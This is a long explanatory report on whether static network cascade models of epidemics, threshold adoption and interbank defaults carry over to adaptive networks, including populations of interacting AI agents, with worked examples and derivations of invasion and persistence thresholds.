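# Do static network cascade models apply to populations of adaptive agents?

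## What a static cascade model assumes

A cascade is the spread of a failure, default, belief or behaviour from a few units to many, because each affected unit affects others. Diseases spread this way, and so can bank failures, power cuts and rumours. Epidemiologists have modelled contagion mathematically for more than a century. Since about 2000, physicists, sociologists and economists have applied similar models to networks to study when a small disturbance stays small and when it reaches almost everyone.

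Most of these models are static, meaning the modeller fixes the links between units in advance and gives each unit a rule that never changes. Real units often react. A bank can stop lending to a borrower it doubts, a person can stay at home during an outbreak, and an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, can switch partners within seconds. A network is adaptive when its links change in response to the states of its nodes and also shape those states. Whether results from static models hold on adaptive networks now matters in practice because many AI agents now interact with one another. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point to social media platforms populated by agents and to cybersecurity incidents caused by swarms of them. (LLMs, or large language models, are the text-generating systems on which most such agents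 run.) In this report, an agent population means many AI agents that exchange messages, tasks, goods or money, whether or not anyone designed their connections.

### Three kinds of model

A network consists of nodes, which stand for the units, and links, which join some pairs of them. In finance, the nodes are banks, funds and insurers, and the links are loans, derivative contracts, ownership ties or holdings of the same assets (Caccioli, *Understanding Financial Contagion*, 2025). A node's degree is the number of links it has. Two networks with the same average degree can have very different structures. Every node in one might have about four links, while the other has a few hubs with hundreds of links and many nodes with only one or two. Interbank networks resemble the one with hubs.

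Epidemic models sort nodes by whether they carry the infection. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a susceptible node catches the infection from each infected neighbour at a rate β, and an infected node recovers at a rate μ and becomes susceptible again. The central quantity is the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone else is susceptible. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) gives R₀ = kβ/μ for a network in which every node has k neighbours. A rare infection grows if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The transmission rate at which R₀ equals 1 is called the invasion threshold. Suppose β is 0.1 a day and μ is 0.2 a day, so an infection lasts five days on average. If each node has four neighbours, R₀ is 2. *Epidemics on social networks* (Kuperman, 2013)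 shows that in a population where everyone can meet everyone, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R₀, which is one half here. These results are averages for large populations. In a small population, the infection can die out by chance even when R₀ is well above 1.

Threshold models suit decisions and failures that take more than one influence to trigger. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), a node switches on once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours are on, and then stays on. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single active neighbour can switch it on, which requires a degree of at most 1/φ. With φ = 0.18, nodes with up to five neighbours are vulnerable. A small seed can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the network. For the same φ, this limits such cascades to networks with an average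 degree between about one and six. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for a cascade to travel far, and above it, most nodes have too many neighbours for one to switch them on. Near the upper end of the range, a network can look safe because global cascades are rare, but Watts saw one in 1,000 random trials there, and it spread to the entire network.

Default-clearing models follow money. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, considered firms that owe one another debts and settle them all at once through a single mechanism. Each firm i pays

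p_i = min(amount owed by i, outside assets of i + payments i receives).

A firm pays in full if it can and otherwise pays out everything it has, so its owners lose their stake before its creditors lose anything. What one firm can pay depends on what others pay it, so all the payments must be calculated together. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. They also gave an efficient algorithm to find it.

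### A default, worked through

In a network of three firms, A owes B 100 and B owes C 100. A holds outside assets worth 110, B holds outside assets worth 45, and C has only its claim on B. A's outside assets then fall to 60.

| | Outside assets | Receives | Pays | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 110 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| A after | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| B before | 45 | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| B after | 45 | 60 | 100 | 5 |
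| C before | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C after | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A pays the 60 it has and defaults on the rest. B now has assets of 105 and a debt of 100, so it pays C in full and survives with equity of 5. A's owners have lost 10 and B's owners 40, so the total loss is still the original shock of 50.

A thinner cushion at B changes how the losses are divided but not their total. With only 20 in outside assets, B could pay C no more than 80, and the losses would be 10 for A, 20 for B and 20 for C. The total stays the same because every payment leaves one firm and arrives at another, so payments cancel in the sum and total equity equals total outside assets. This holds as long as all debts are between firms in the system and bankruptcy itself costs nothing.

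The outcome also depends on the payment rule. Caccioli describes a widely used alternative, Furfine's algorithm, in which the creditors of a failed bank lose their whole claim. This may be more realistic in the days before a liquidator pays anyone. Under this rule B loses 100 instead of 40. That exceeds its equity of 45, so B also fails and C writes off its own claim of 100. The same links and shock now produce two defaults instead of one, and C's loss alone is twice the shock. Caccioli shows that when claims are spread evenly over many borrowers, this rule becomes Watts's threshold model, in which a bank fails when the share of its borrowers that have failed exceeds a ratio set by its equity.

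### The assumptions

All three models keep their links fixed during the cascade. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues consider this a fair approximation when the contagion moves much faster than the network changes, and give the internet as an example of a slowly changing network. They also note that people avoid contacts during an outbreak, which removes links where the infection is. In the SIS example above, if nodes drop two of their four contacts, R₀ falls from 2 to 1, the point at which the infection stops growing. Adaptive versions of the SIS model include this avoidance. Caccioli writes that financial networks also change as loans mature, banks sign new ones and investors rebalance portfolios, but that most research has used static networks because data were scarce and simpler models had to come first.

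Each unit also follows a fixed rule. An SIS node transmits at a constant rate, however many neighbours have fallen ill. A Watts node never revises its threshold or switches off. A firm in the clearing model pays what it can, but it does not anticipate A's trouble and call in its loan early. The form of the rule is also an assumption. Watts made the threshold a fraction of the neighbours, arguing that each signal matters less to someone who receives many. Baumann and Starnini object that threshold models have "long settled this question by assumption". They measured the responses of language-model agents and found that they depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction.

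A static cascade model also assumes that failures spread only through links. Caccioli distinguishes direct contagion, through a contract such as a loan, from indirect contagion, in which one institution sells assets under stress and the lower price hurts every other holder. He also separates losses, which pass from borrower to lender, from withdrawals of funding, which pass from lender to borrower. The A-B-C example includes only direct losses from borrower to lender. Leaving out the other channels looks serious, because researchers who have fitted models of direct default to real interbank data have typically found little contagion. Either interbank networks are safe or much of the danger spreads in other ways. AI agents with the same flaw can also fail together without exchanging a message. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which adapts epidemic equations to AI agents,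 lists shared prompts and common model versions among the things that can make failures cluster.

How much of the network the modeller must know depends on the model. Watts's calculation requires only the distributions of degrees and thresholds. The clearing calculation requires every debt, and a missing one can change who defaults. For example, if the modeller omits B's claim on A, B looks insolvent before any shock occurs. Data are incomplete even for banks. Caccioli notes that much of the empirical work covers national interbank systems because regulatory boundaries limit what researchers can see. Where AI agents find one another as they work, a full list of links may not exist until the cascade is over.

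Finally, a static cascade model assumes that measuring the risk does not change it. A virus does not respond to a forecast of its spread, but a bank that learns how its regulator scores it may rearrange its lending, and investors who measure risk may all act on the result in the same way. Caccioli warns that institutions' efforts to reduce their own risks can unintentionally increase systemic risk, the risk that the whole system collapses.

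### What it would mean for a result to carry over

None of these assumptions is literally true of banks or people, but a model that makes them can still be useful. How much the inaccuracy matters depends on what someone uses the model for, and "the model applies" can mean at least four things.

The weakest claim is that the model's mechanism can also operate among adaptive agents. One default can cause another, and a small shock can spread far through a chain of vulnerable nodes. A single well-documented case is enough to support this claim, which would still hold even if agents learned and changed their links considerably. But the claim doesn't help us estimate how often the mechanism operates or decide which network to prefer.

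A stronger claim is that a static model's rankings still hold when agents adapt, such as which of two networks is more dangerous or which node to protect. Even without adaptation, these rankings can depend on network density and on how agents communicate. In Watts's model, the best-connected nodes are the critical triggers when the network is sparse, but when it is dense, nodes of average degree are more likely to be the trigger because there are so many of them. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, used an epidemic-type model of false claims passing between AI agents. They found that whether a denser network is riskier can depend on how the same agents divide their communication. When every link carried a fixed amount of exposure and one in three exposed agents adopted the claim, an increase from 16 links per agent to 30 raised the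 invasion factor (their counterpart of R₀) from 0.64 to 1.20, across the threshold. When each sender instead had a fixed communication budget to divide among its recipients, the factor stayed at 0.6 at every density.

The threshold at which small disturbances turn into large ones, whether expressed as a transmission rate, average degree or seed size, does not necessarily carry over from a static model. Watts claimed that his qualitative results hold across random networks in general, but that the position of the cascade window moves considerably with the distributions of degree and individual thresholds. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* likewise cautions that limited capacity, repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and policy gates can all shift the threshold for AI systems, so R₀ has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be read off a benchmark.

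The strongest claim is that the predicted size or loss carries over to adaptive agents, such as half the population infected, or 50 lost and B left with 5. A regulator who sets capital requirements needs something close to this, and so does a company deciding how many agents it can safely connect. A correct threshold is not enough for either of them. In simulations by Niu and colleagues with 32 agents and the invasion factor held at 1.2, the chance that a false claim reached at least seven agents still ranged from 0.158 to 0.282, depending on how many links each agent had. Baumann and Starnini, however, predicted both the tipping points and the final sizes of cascades among language-model agents, with small deviations, after measuring how a single agent responds at each degree. Their networks were fixed and their agents had no memory, so the assumptions about links and rules were true by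 construction.

### What AI agents add

AI agents are easier to model than people in one respect, because a researcher can measure their response function, which is the probability that an agent adopts or fails given how many contacts it has and how many of them already have. The researcher can put the same prompt to a language model hundreds of times and record how often it agrees. But the response may depend on anything in the prompt. Baumann and Starnini list the agent's memory of past interactions, its persona, its incentives and the underlying model, and leaving any of these out of the measurement could cause error. For example, an agent that remembers being misled yesterday has a different prompt today and may respond differently.

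Some newer models include part of this. The model by Niu and colleagues lets an agent reject a claim before passing it on, correct itself afterwards, and later lose the correction. But its agents do these things at constant rates and along links they did not choose. While a claim is still spreading, an agent in actual use might stop answering an unreliable partner, ask a third agent whether the claim is true, or hand the task to an agent it has never dealt with.

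## Theory: epidemics in which nodes avoid infected contacts

An AI agent rewires its network when it stops answering an unreliable partner and turns to another. Physicists and applied mathematicians have studied the same kind of rewiring in people who avoid the sick, mostly with the SIS model. *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, 2006) added a single rule to that model, and many later models build on that version.

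In each time step, the infection crosses each link between a susceptible and an infected node with probability p, and each infected node recovers with probability r. These probabilities correspond to β and μ in the ordinary SIS model. Under the new rule, the susceptible node on such a link also drops it with probability w and links to a randomly chosen susceptible node instead, so the total number of links stays constant. Gross and colleagues simulated 100,000 nodes with a mean degree k of 20 and set r to 0.002, so an infection lasts 500 steps on average.

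### Two opposed effects

Rewiring isolates infected nodes, which makes it hard for a new infection to get started. If w is 0.02, an infected node with 20 susceptible neighbours keeps only about seven of those links after 50 steps and almost none after 500.

But rewiring redirects every dropped link to a susceptible node, so susceptible nodes become better connected. To isolate this effect, Gross and colleagues switched off infection and recovery and let rewiring run until no links remained between infected and susceptible nodes. The mean degree was then (1 + i)k among susceptible nodes and ik among infected nodes, where i is the infected share and k is the mean degree of the whole network. With half the nodes infected and k = 20, susceptible nodes average 30 links and infected nodes average 10. When infection and recovery are switched on, the separation is never complete, and an infection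 that reaches the dense susceptible cluster spreads through it quickly.

The balance between these effects depends on how common the infection is. When few nodes are infected, thousands of susceptible nodes share the redirected links and each gains very few, but when most are infected, the few remaining susceptible nodes each gain many. Do and Gross (2010), in *Contact processes and moment closure on adaptive networks*, attribute the model's unusual behaviour to this asymmetry, which makes a small group of infected nodes easier to isolate than a small group of susceptible ones.

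### From the equations to two thresholds

Gross and colleagues described the system with three equations. Write SS, SI and II for the number of links of each kind per node, and s = 1 − i for the susceptible share:

di/dt = p·SI − r·i

d(II)/dt = p·SI·(1 + SI/s) − 2r·II

d(SS)/dt = (r + w)·SI − 2p·SI·SS/s

The first equation adds new infections and subtracts recoveries. In the second, each infection turns the link it crossed into an II link. The newly infected node's links to other infected neighbours, of which there are SI/s on average, also become II links. An II link ends when either node recovers. In the third, SI links become SS links through recovery or rewiring, and SS links become SI links when one end catches the infection from another neighbour. The equations rely on the pair approximation, which assumes that a susceptible node's chance of having one infected neighbour does not depend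 on the state of its other neighbours.

The states at which the system can rest follow from setting all three rates to zero. This is a derivation from the paper's equations, and the paper itself doesn't print the result. The first equation gives SI = ri/p, the third gives SS = (r + w)s/2p, and the second gives II = (i/2)(1 + ri/ps). Since each link joins two nodes, the three must add up to k/2. Multiplying that sum by 2p gives

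2ri + (r + w)s + pi + ri²/s = pk.

The terms in r combine to r(s + i)²/s, which is just r/s because s + i = 1. What remains is

p = [w(1 − i) + r/(1 − i)] / (k − i).

Tunc and Shaw (2012), in *Effects of community structure on epidemic spread in an adaptive network*, give an equivalent quadratic equation for i.

As i shrinks to zero, p approaches the invasion threshold, (r + w)/k. With k = 20, r = 0.002 and w = 0.02, this threshold is 0.0011, eleven times its value without rewiring (0.0001). As i increases from zero, p falls to a minimum of about 0.00065 at i = 0.68 and then rises. That minimum is the persistence threshold, the transmission rate above which an already widespread contagion survives.

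Between the two thresholds the system is bistable: it has two stable outcomes under the same conditions, and which one occurs depends on its history. At p = 0.0009 the formula has two solutions, i = 0.86 and i = 0.24. A stability calculation on the three equations, which tests whether small disturbances grow or fade, shows that the 86% state is stable and the 24% state is not. The infection-free state is also stable, because 0.0009 is below the invasion threshold. This agrees with the bifurcation diagrams of Gross and colleagues, which plot the infected share against p and show a stable upper branch meeting an unstable one at the persistence threshold. The 24% state lies on the boundary between the infection dying out and taking over, but it is only a rough guide to how large an outbreak must be to take over, because the boundary also depends on how the links are arranged.

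Gross and colleagues also estimated the invasion threshold directly, as

p* = w / (k(1 − exp(−w/r))).

This gives 0.0010 instead of 0.0011. The values differ because every infection lasts exactly 1/r steps in their estimate, while in the three equations infections end at random, after 1/r steps on average. Random durations make invasion slightly harder, because short infections lose some chances to spread and long ones gain few, since most susceptible neighbours have already left. The two formulas agree when w is zero and never differ by more than about 30%.

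Dou (2023), in *Simulation Algorithms for Markovian and Non-Markovian Epidemics*, rebuilt the model with different simulation software, continuous time and 10,000 nodes. With rewiring 100 times as fast as recovery, he found an invasion threshold of about 4.6 times the recovery rate and a persistence threshold of about 1.52 times. The three equations give 5.05 and about 1.34, which are off by up to 15%. The wide gap between the thresholds also appears in his simulations, so it is not an artefact of the original code.

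### What a static model would have predicted

A static model of the same network has the same k and r but no rewiring.

| | Static network | Rewiring, w = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion threshold | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Persistence threshold | 0.0001 | 0.00065 |
| New cases per first case at p = 0.0009 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Infected share of an established contagion at p = 0.0009 | 88% | 86% |
| Infected share just above the invasion threshold | near 0 | 89% |

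At p = 0.0009 the static model wrongly predicts that a contagion will spread from a single case. It gives a basic reproduction number of 9, but that case actually causes only 0.8 new ones, and the infection dies out. The model is nearly right, however, about how far an established contagion spreads, because avoidance does little once most nodes are infected and the remaining susceptible nodes are more exposed than one might expect. By the equations above, each has about 38 links, nearly twice the original average, and 14 of them lead to infected nodes.

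The static threshold is cautious here, because it is far below the value of p at which the danger begins. The static model's error about abruptness is more worrying. In a static SIS network, the infected share rises smoothly from zero as p passes the threshold, so someone who increases p slowly will see small outbreaks first. With rewiring, there are no small lasting outbreaks, and the infected share jumps from almost nothing to 89% at p = 0.0011.

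The operator also cannot undo the jump by returning p to its earlier value. The contagion survives until p has fallen by about 40%, to 0.00065, and then collapses from 68% to zero. Physicists call this path dependence hysteresis. Tests that release one infected node into a healthy network would reveal the invasion threshold but not the persistence threshold, so a system could pass every such test and still be unable to recover from a large failure.

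*Fast-variable reduction to complex contagion unifies epidemic models* (Hébert-Dufresne, Simon and Kiss, 2026) shows that the jump and hysteresis appear only if the rewiring rate w exceeds r(k + 1)/(k − 1). The formula derived above gives the same condition, which contradicts the claim by Gross and colleagues that hysteresis appears at all finite rewiring rates, however slow. For k = 20 and r = 0.002, the limit is 0.0022, so nodes must abandon infected contacts slightly faster than infected nodes recover. With slower avoidance, the static model gets the threshold wrong by a factor of about two at most, but correctly predicts that the infected share grows smoothly and that the process is reversible.

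### Oscillations and fluctuations

With faster rewiring, an established contagion may not settle. Isolation reduces infections, recovering nodes join a well-connected susceptible cluster, the infection gets back into that cluster, and the infected share climbs again. In the three equations, the established state starts to lose stability this way at a w of about 0.06. At somewhat higher rewiring rates, Gross and colleagues found lasting oscillations, but only in a narrow range of p just above the point where the contagion collapses. Dou reproduced these oscillations with rewiring 300 times as fast as recovery. They seem to depend heavily on the rewiring rule. Do and Gross report that the oscillations are much larger and occur over a much wider range when rewiring becomes more effective as the infection spreads.

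Shaw and Schwartz (2008), in *Fluctuating epidemics on adaptive networks*, studied an SIRS model, in which infected nodes recover, stay immune for a while and then become susceptible again. Both susceptible and immune nodes avoid infected ones. They again found bistability. Their equations also predicted oscillations, but simulations with up to 400,000 nodes never produced any, which is a reason not to trust the equations alone on this point.

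The simulations did show large random fluctuations. As p fell towards the persistence threshold, where the contagion collapses, the infected share varied more relative to its average. Halving the distance to the threshold increased this relative variation by about 50% in the simulations, but by only about 20% in the equations. The average lifetime of the contagion also fell. In a finite population, chance eventually ends every SIS or SIRS epidemic, and near the threshold this happens soon enough to observe. A single predicted size is therefore a poor summary of risk there, even when the average is accurate.

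Shaw and Schwartz also found that rewiring delays outbreaks. The number of healthy nodes with an infected neighbour peaked before the number of infected nodes did, by roughly 10% of the average infectious period. Counting these exposed nodes would give a little warning.

### Blind replacement, unequal nodes and separate communities

Under the 2006 rule, susceptible nodes always replace an infected partner with a healthy one. Suppose instead that they recognise an infected partner but choose the new one without knowing whether it is infected. In the equations, w becomes w(1 − i), because only a share 1 − i of the new links reach susceptible nodes. The invasion threshold stays at 0.0011, since almost all nodes are healthy when an infection first arrives. The persistence threshold falls from 0.00065 to about 0.00042, because a node that drops one infected partner during a large epidemic will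 probably link to another. Do and Gross describe a model by Zanette and Risau-Gusmán in which infected nodes can rewire as well. Isolation is less effective in that model too, but rewiring still suppresses the disease.

Yang, Tang and Gross (2015), in *Large epidemic thresholds emerge in heterogeneous networks of heterogeneous nodes*, modelled an adaptive network in which some nodes were much more likely than others to catch the infection. Nodes that are often infected keep losing links, and resistant ones gain them. When one type was 13 times as susceptible as the other, the resistant type ended up with about 3.6 times as many links. The hubs were therefore the nodes least likely to catch the infection, which made it harder for the epidemic to invade. In static networks, a wide spread of degrees usually makes invasion easier. Yang and colleagues warn that a campaign to vaccinate the best-connected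 nodes could reach those that need it least.

Such a network therefore has more than one invasion threshold. A network that has already had an epidemic resists the next one better than a network that has never had one, even after the last infected node has recovered, because its links stay as they were when the epidemic ended. Yang and colleagues simulated both starting points and found a higher threshold in the adapted network. Measuring the threshold on a newly built network would understate the resistance of one that has already had an epidemic.

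Rewiring can also defeat a barrier that would work in a static model. Tunc and Shaw divided 10,000 nodes into two communities, one with an average degree of about 28 and the other with about 12, with only one link in 10,000 crossing between them. With fixed links, the infection thrived in the dense community and stayed close to zero in the sparse one over a range of p. With rewiring, that outcome never lasted. Nodes in the dense community dropped infected contacts, and some of the replacement links went to the healthy community, which grew denser until it could support the infection itself. Reducing the number of crossing links only delayed this, and the delay was inversely proportional to that number. In a more lopsided version, the infection later died out in the second community and then came back, in very long cycles.

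The delay could still be useful. Tunc and Shaw note that weakly linked communities take so long to settle that a real epidemic might never reach that settled state. A company that separates its AI agents into loosely linked groups may need protection only until it finds and repairs a fault.

### When rewiring splits the network

In an epidemic, rewiring protects susceptible nodes from infected ones. With opinions, each side can persuade or avoid the other, and rewiring can split the population into disconnected groups. Do and Gross review the model by Holme and Newman (2006), often called a coevolving voter model because opinions and links change together. It starts with many opinions assigned at random. At each step, a randomly chosen node either moves one of its links to a node that shares its opinion, with probability φ, or copies a neighbour's opinion. The process stops when no link joins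 nodes that disagree.

In simulations with 3,200 nodes and a mean degree of four, most nodes ended up in one large group with a single opinion when φ was below about 0.458, while above that value the network broke into many small groups that agreed internally and had no links to one another. A static model of the same network cannot produce this break-up because its links do not change. Fragmentation limits the spread of a false belief that starts in one part of a population, but it also stops corrections from reaching those who hold it.

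Some details of these models matter little. Do and Gross report a similar pattern of group sizes in a model by Gil and Zanette, where there are only two opinions and nodes cut links without replacing them. A seemingly more trivial detail, which node copies which, matters a lot. Nardini and colleagues, whose work Do and Gross also review, compared two versions of a two-opinion model. Both versions pick a random node and then one of its neighbours. In the first, the node copies the neighbour, and in the second, the neighbour copies the node. Supporters of the majority opinion tend to have more links, so a random neighbour is more likely to belong to the majority. When nodes copy their neighbours, the majority therefore grows, and the time to reach agreement rises only with the logarithm of the population size. When neighbours copy nodes, the minority keeps recovering, and the time rises exponentially.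 Among AI agents, the first version would correspond to an agent asking a contact for its view, and the second to an agent sending out its own.

Yang and colleagues point out that the pair approximation locates the thresholds of the adaptive SIS model but performs poorly when a network breaks apart, as happens in adaptive voter models.

### Reactions that leave the threshold alone

Recent theory shows that adaptation does not always raise the invasion threshold or create bistability. *Higher-order adaptive behaviors outperform pairwise strategies in mitigating contagion dynamics* (2026) compares six strategies in which nodes become more cautious as more of the contacts or groups around them are infected. For ordinary contagion from one node to another, none of the six changes the threshold. *Adaptive behaviors neutralize bistable explosive transitions in higher-order contagion* (2026) explains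 why. Close to the threshold, the infected share approaches zero, so the reaction to it also fades and can't shift the transition. Rewiring is different because each infected contact triggers it at the full rate w, even if that contact is the only infected node in the network. A static threshold could therefore be accurate for AI agents that only grow careful when errors become common around them but, with the numbers used above, eleven times too low for agents that drop a partner at its first error.

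The same work reaches the opposite result on bistability for higher-order contagion, in which several infected members of a group together infect others more effectively than they would one at a time. This makes sudden jumps possible even without adaptation. Both adaptive strategies tested shrank the bistable range, and one removed it. *Higher-order network adaptivity* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on the kind of adaptation. Pairwise-like adaptation reduces bistability by breaking up the groups that the contagion needs, but it also isolates small outbreaks more easily than large ones, which creates bistability. The second effect is stronger. Higher-order adaptation only works against bistability, and it can remove the jumps that pairwise-like adaptation causes, even when group contagion plays no part. Network density also matters. In *Localized risk perception triggers early behavioral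 adaptations in epidemics on networks* (2025), nodes reduce contacts when they perceive risk nearby. Adding links at first strengthened the overall response, but in very dense networks the effect weakened and the epidemic approached its course without contact reduction.

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues offer a way to organise these results. Links near an infected node usually rearrange much faster than the epidemic grows, so the average rate at which each infected node infects others settles to a value that depends only on how many nodes are infected. The epidemic emerges gradually if that rate falls as the infection spreads, and with a jump if it rises. In the rewiring model, the rate rises once w is large enough, because avoidance is less effective in a large epidemic. The simplified equations closely matched the full ones in models with fixed links, rewiring, group contagion and two interacting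 infections.

Their result also implies that, close to the threshold, observers cannot identify the mechanism behind an outbreak from the infected share over time, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. A sudden jump could come from rewiring or from group pressure, and the remedies differ. For instance, faster avoidance widens the bistable range in the 2006 model, while caution narrows it in the group-contagion model. Observers would need to record individual links and reactions to tell the mechanisms apart.

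### Visible infection, free links and no learning

All of these results come from mathematics or simulation, so they show what avoidance can do under stated rules but don't establish how people or agents actually behave. The least realistic rule may be that nodes can see who is infected. Shaw and Schwartz acknowledge that they assume perfect knowledge of both current and potential partners, and suggest that future models also simulate the spread of information about the disease.

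The protection from rewiring depends heavily on the assumption that nodes recognise infected neighbours. In the worked example at p = 0.0009, an infected node causes 0.8 new cases if its neighbours recognise it, and 9 if they never do, as in the static model. If one infected node in ten shows no sign, the average is about 1.6 and the contagion invades. This simple count ignores some repeat infections, but it suggests that a small minority of hidden infections could cancel most of the protection. A compromised AI agent that keeps producing normal-looking answers would be one of these hidden infections.

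These models also assume that a node replaces a dropped contact at once, that the new partner always accepts, and that no node runs out of capacity, even when susceptible nodes have 38 links instead of 20. Do and Gross note that modellers favour rewiring partly because a constant number of links makes simulation easier. But the replacement links make the susceptible cluster dense, which causes the jump and the hysteresis. If overloaded agents refused new partners, or if nodes didn't replace the contacts they dropped, the invasion threshold could still rise, but the persistence threshold and the infected share might be quite different. Tunc and Shaw list cutting or temporarily deactivating links as a future extension.

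Finally, the nodes do not learn. In the 2006 model, w stays constant throughout an epidemic, and nodes are as likely to form a link with a node that has just recovered as with one that has never been infected. The arrangement of links can reflect past infections, but no node remembers who infected it, anticipates the next outbreak or weighs the value of a contact against its risk.

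## Theory: how fast links change compared with how fast failure spreads

Links also change for reasons unrelated to infection. Loans mature, people move to new teams, and a scheduler sends each task to whichever AI agent is free. This turnover doesn't protect healthy nodes, because infected nodes get new partners just as easily. Its effect depends on how fast links change compared with how fast the contagion spreads.

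*Activity driven modeling of time varying networks* (Perra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2012) describes two limits. In the quenched limit, links change so slowly that they are effectively fixed for the whole cascade. In the annealed limit, they change so fast that no partnership lasts, and every contact is effectively with a random member of the population. Both limits simplify the mathematics because the modeller can ignore one of the two speeds. Many real cases lie between these limits. *Individual-based approach to epidemic processes on arbitrary dynamic contact networks* (Rocha and Masuda, 2016) notes that contact networks and epidemics often change on comparable timescales.

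### Four links per node

Volz and Meyers (2007), in *SIR epidemics in dynamic contact networks*, built a susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model that covers the whole range. Nodes that recover cannot be infected again. Each node keeps the same number of links, k, but pairs of links swap ends at random, so a new contact replaces each existing one at a rate ρ. As before, β is the transmission rate along each link and μ is the recovery rate.

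Suppose every node has four links and β is 0.4 times μ. If links are fixed, an infected node transmits along a given link before recovering with probability β/(β + μ) = 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. One of its four links leads back to the node that infected it, so it can infect only three others. Each case after the first causes an average of 3 × 0.4/1.4, or about 0.86, new ones, and the outbreak dies out. In a large network with few short loops, an outbreak that starts from one node reaches nine nodes on average, including the first.

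If links reshuffle instantly, all four of an infected node's links lead to susceptible nodes throughout its infection, so each infected node causes an average of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 new infections. An outbreak that doesn't die out early infects about 64% of the population before it runs short of susceptible nodes.

The nodes are equally infectious in both cases, but when links are fixed, some transmissions go to partners who are already infected. The simple formula R₀ = kβ/μ ignores these wasted transmissions, so it gives 1.6 whether or not the links change. On a fixed network, it is accurate only when nodes have many links and rarely transmit along any one of them.

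To find R₀ between the limits, follow one link of an infected node. While the partner is susceptible, the link transmits at rate β. After that it is useless until a swap brings a new partner, and the infected node's recovery ends the process. A link that begins with a susceptible partner causes β(ρ + μ)/[μ(β + ρ + μ)] new cases on average. The link to the infector begins useless and causes βρ/[μ(β + ρ + μ)]. Adding the infector's link to the other k − 1 gives

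R₀ = (β/μ) × [kρ + (k − 1)μ] / (ρ + μ + β).

The 2007 equations give the same threshold when nearly everyone is susceptible. In *Epidemic thresholds in dynamic contact networks* (2009), Volz and Meyers derived R₀ for networks where nodes have different numbers of links, and concluded that static approximations of dynamic networks can be inadequate.

| Average changes per link during one infection (ρ/μ) | New cases per case |
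|---|---|
| 0 (fixed links) | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 1.51 |
| Instant reshuffling | 1.60 |

The outbreak crosses the threshold when the rate of link change, ρ, is only a third of the recovery rate, μ. An average link then lasts three times as long as an average infection, so most of a node's links would stay in place while it is infected.

### When a snapshot is good enough

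The formula for R₀ is a weighted average of the fixed-link value and the instant-reshuffling value, with a weight of ρ/(ρ + β + μ) on instant reshuffling. A snapshot of the network therefore gives R₀ to within a tenth of the gap between these two values if ρ is below (β + μ)/9. In the four-link example, this accuracy requires links to last at least 6.4 infectious periods on average. The fully mixed model is equally accurate if ρ is above 9(β + μ).

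An error of 0.07 in R₀ matters only when R₀ is close to 1. If the snapshot gives 0.5, the failure still dies out, but if it gives 0.97, the true value may be above 1. Turnover can only raise R₀ in this model, so the snapshot can miss an outbreak but can't predict a false one. With avoidance the error went the other way, and the static model predicted outbreaks that did not occur.

Volz and Meyers compared their equations with 1,000 simulated outbreaks on each of two kinds of network. The predicted curve ran through the middle of the simulated ones, and the final sizes agreed well. However, outbreaks took off at very different times, so the equations poorly predict when a particular outbreak will become visible.

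Volz and Meyers also applied the model to a 1996 syphilis outbreak among adolescents in Atlanta, using interviews with 34 people and data on 204 traced contacts. They estimated ρ at 0.032 and μ at 0.0065 per day, so each contact changed about five times during one infectious period. Neither a fixed network nor full mixing describes this rate of change well. But even with link turnover included, the model predicted that 97% of the population would become infected, while the estimated prevalence was 35%. Volz and Meyers call 97% a worst case because treatment shortened infections during the outbreak, and they warn that the transmission and recovery rates were very uncertain.

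An average turnover rate can also mislead when some links are permanent and others brief. *Edge-Based Compartmental Modelling of an SIR Epidemic* (Barnard, Kiss and colleagues, 2018) models people with a permanent community and a changing set of outside contacts. Similarly, a company's AI agents might have fixed roles in a workflow but call outside services as needed. If three of the four links in the example are permanent and one reshuffles instantly, R₀ is about 1.08. This calculation counts the cases that arrive by each kind of link separately and ignores clusters of mutual contacts. One brief link in four is therefore enough to make the outbreak grow, even though a map of the network would be three-quarters correct at any later date.

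### Maps that merge contacts over time

A snapshot shows a network at one moment, but most network data are collected over a period. An analyst with a month of message logs might draw a link between every two agents that exchanged a message. Merging links this way can misrepresent the network. Perra and colleagues studied co-authorship in a physics journal, messages on Twitter and film casts. In the journal data, the network for a single year was fragmented. Merging 10 or 30 years of papers produced a much denser network with prominent hubs, which did not exist in any one year.

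A node's activity, meaning its share of all interactions in a given period, was a steadier measure than its degree. The distribution of activity hardly changed with the length of the period, while the distribution of degrees changed considerably. This finding led to a model in which each node has an activity rate a. At each step, active nodes form a few links to randomly chosen nodes, and all links disappear before the next step. When the steps are merged into one network, hubs appear because some nodes are active more often than others.

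For the SIS model on such a network, an infection can invade if

λ⟨k⟩/μ > 2⟨a⟩ / (⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩).

Here λ is the chance that a contact transmits the infection, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts per unit of time, and ⟨a⟩ and ⟨a²⟩ are the averages of the activity rate and its square. If all nodes are equally active, the right-hand side is 1, the same threshold as with full mixing. If a tenth of the nodes are ten times as active as the rest, it falls to 0.73, so an infection can invade at a 27% lower transmission rate.

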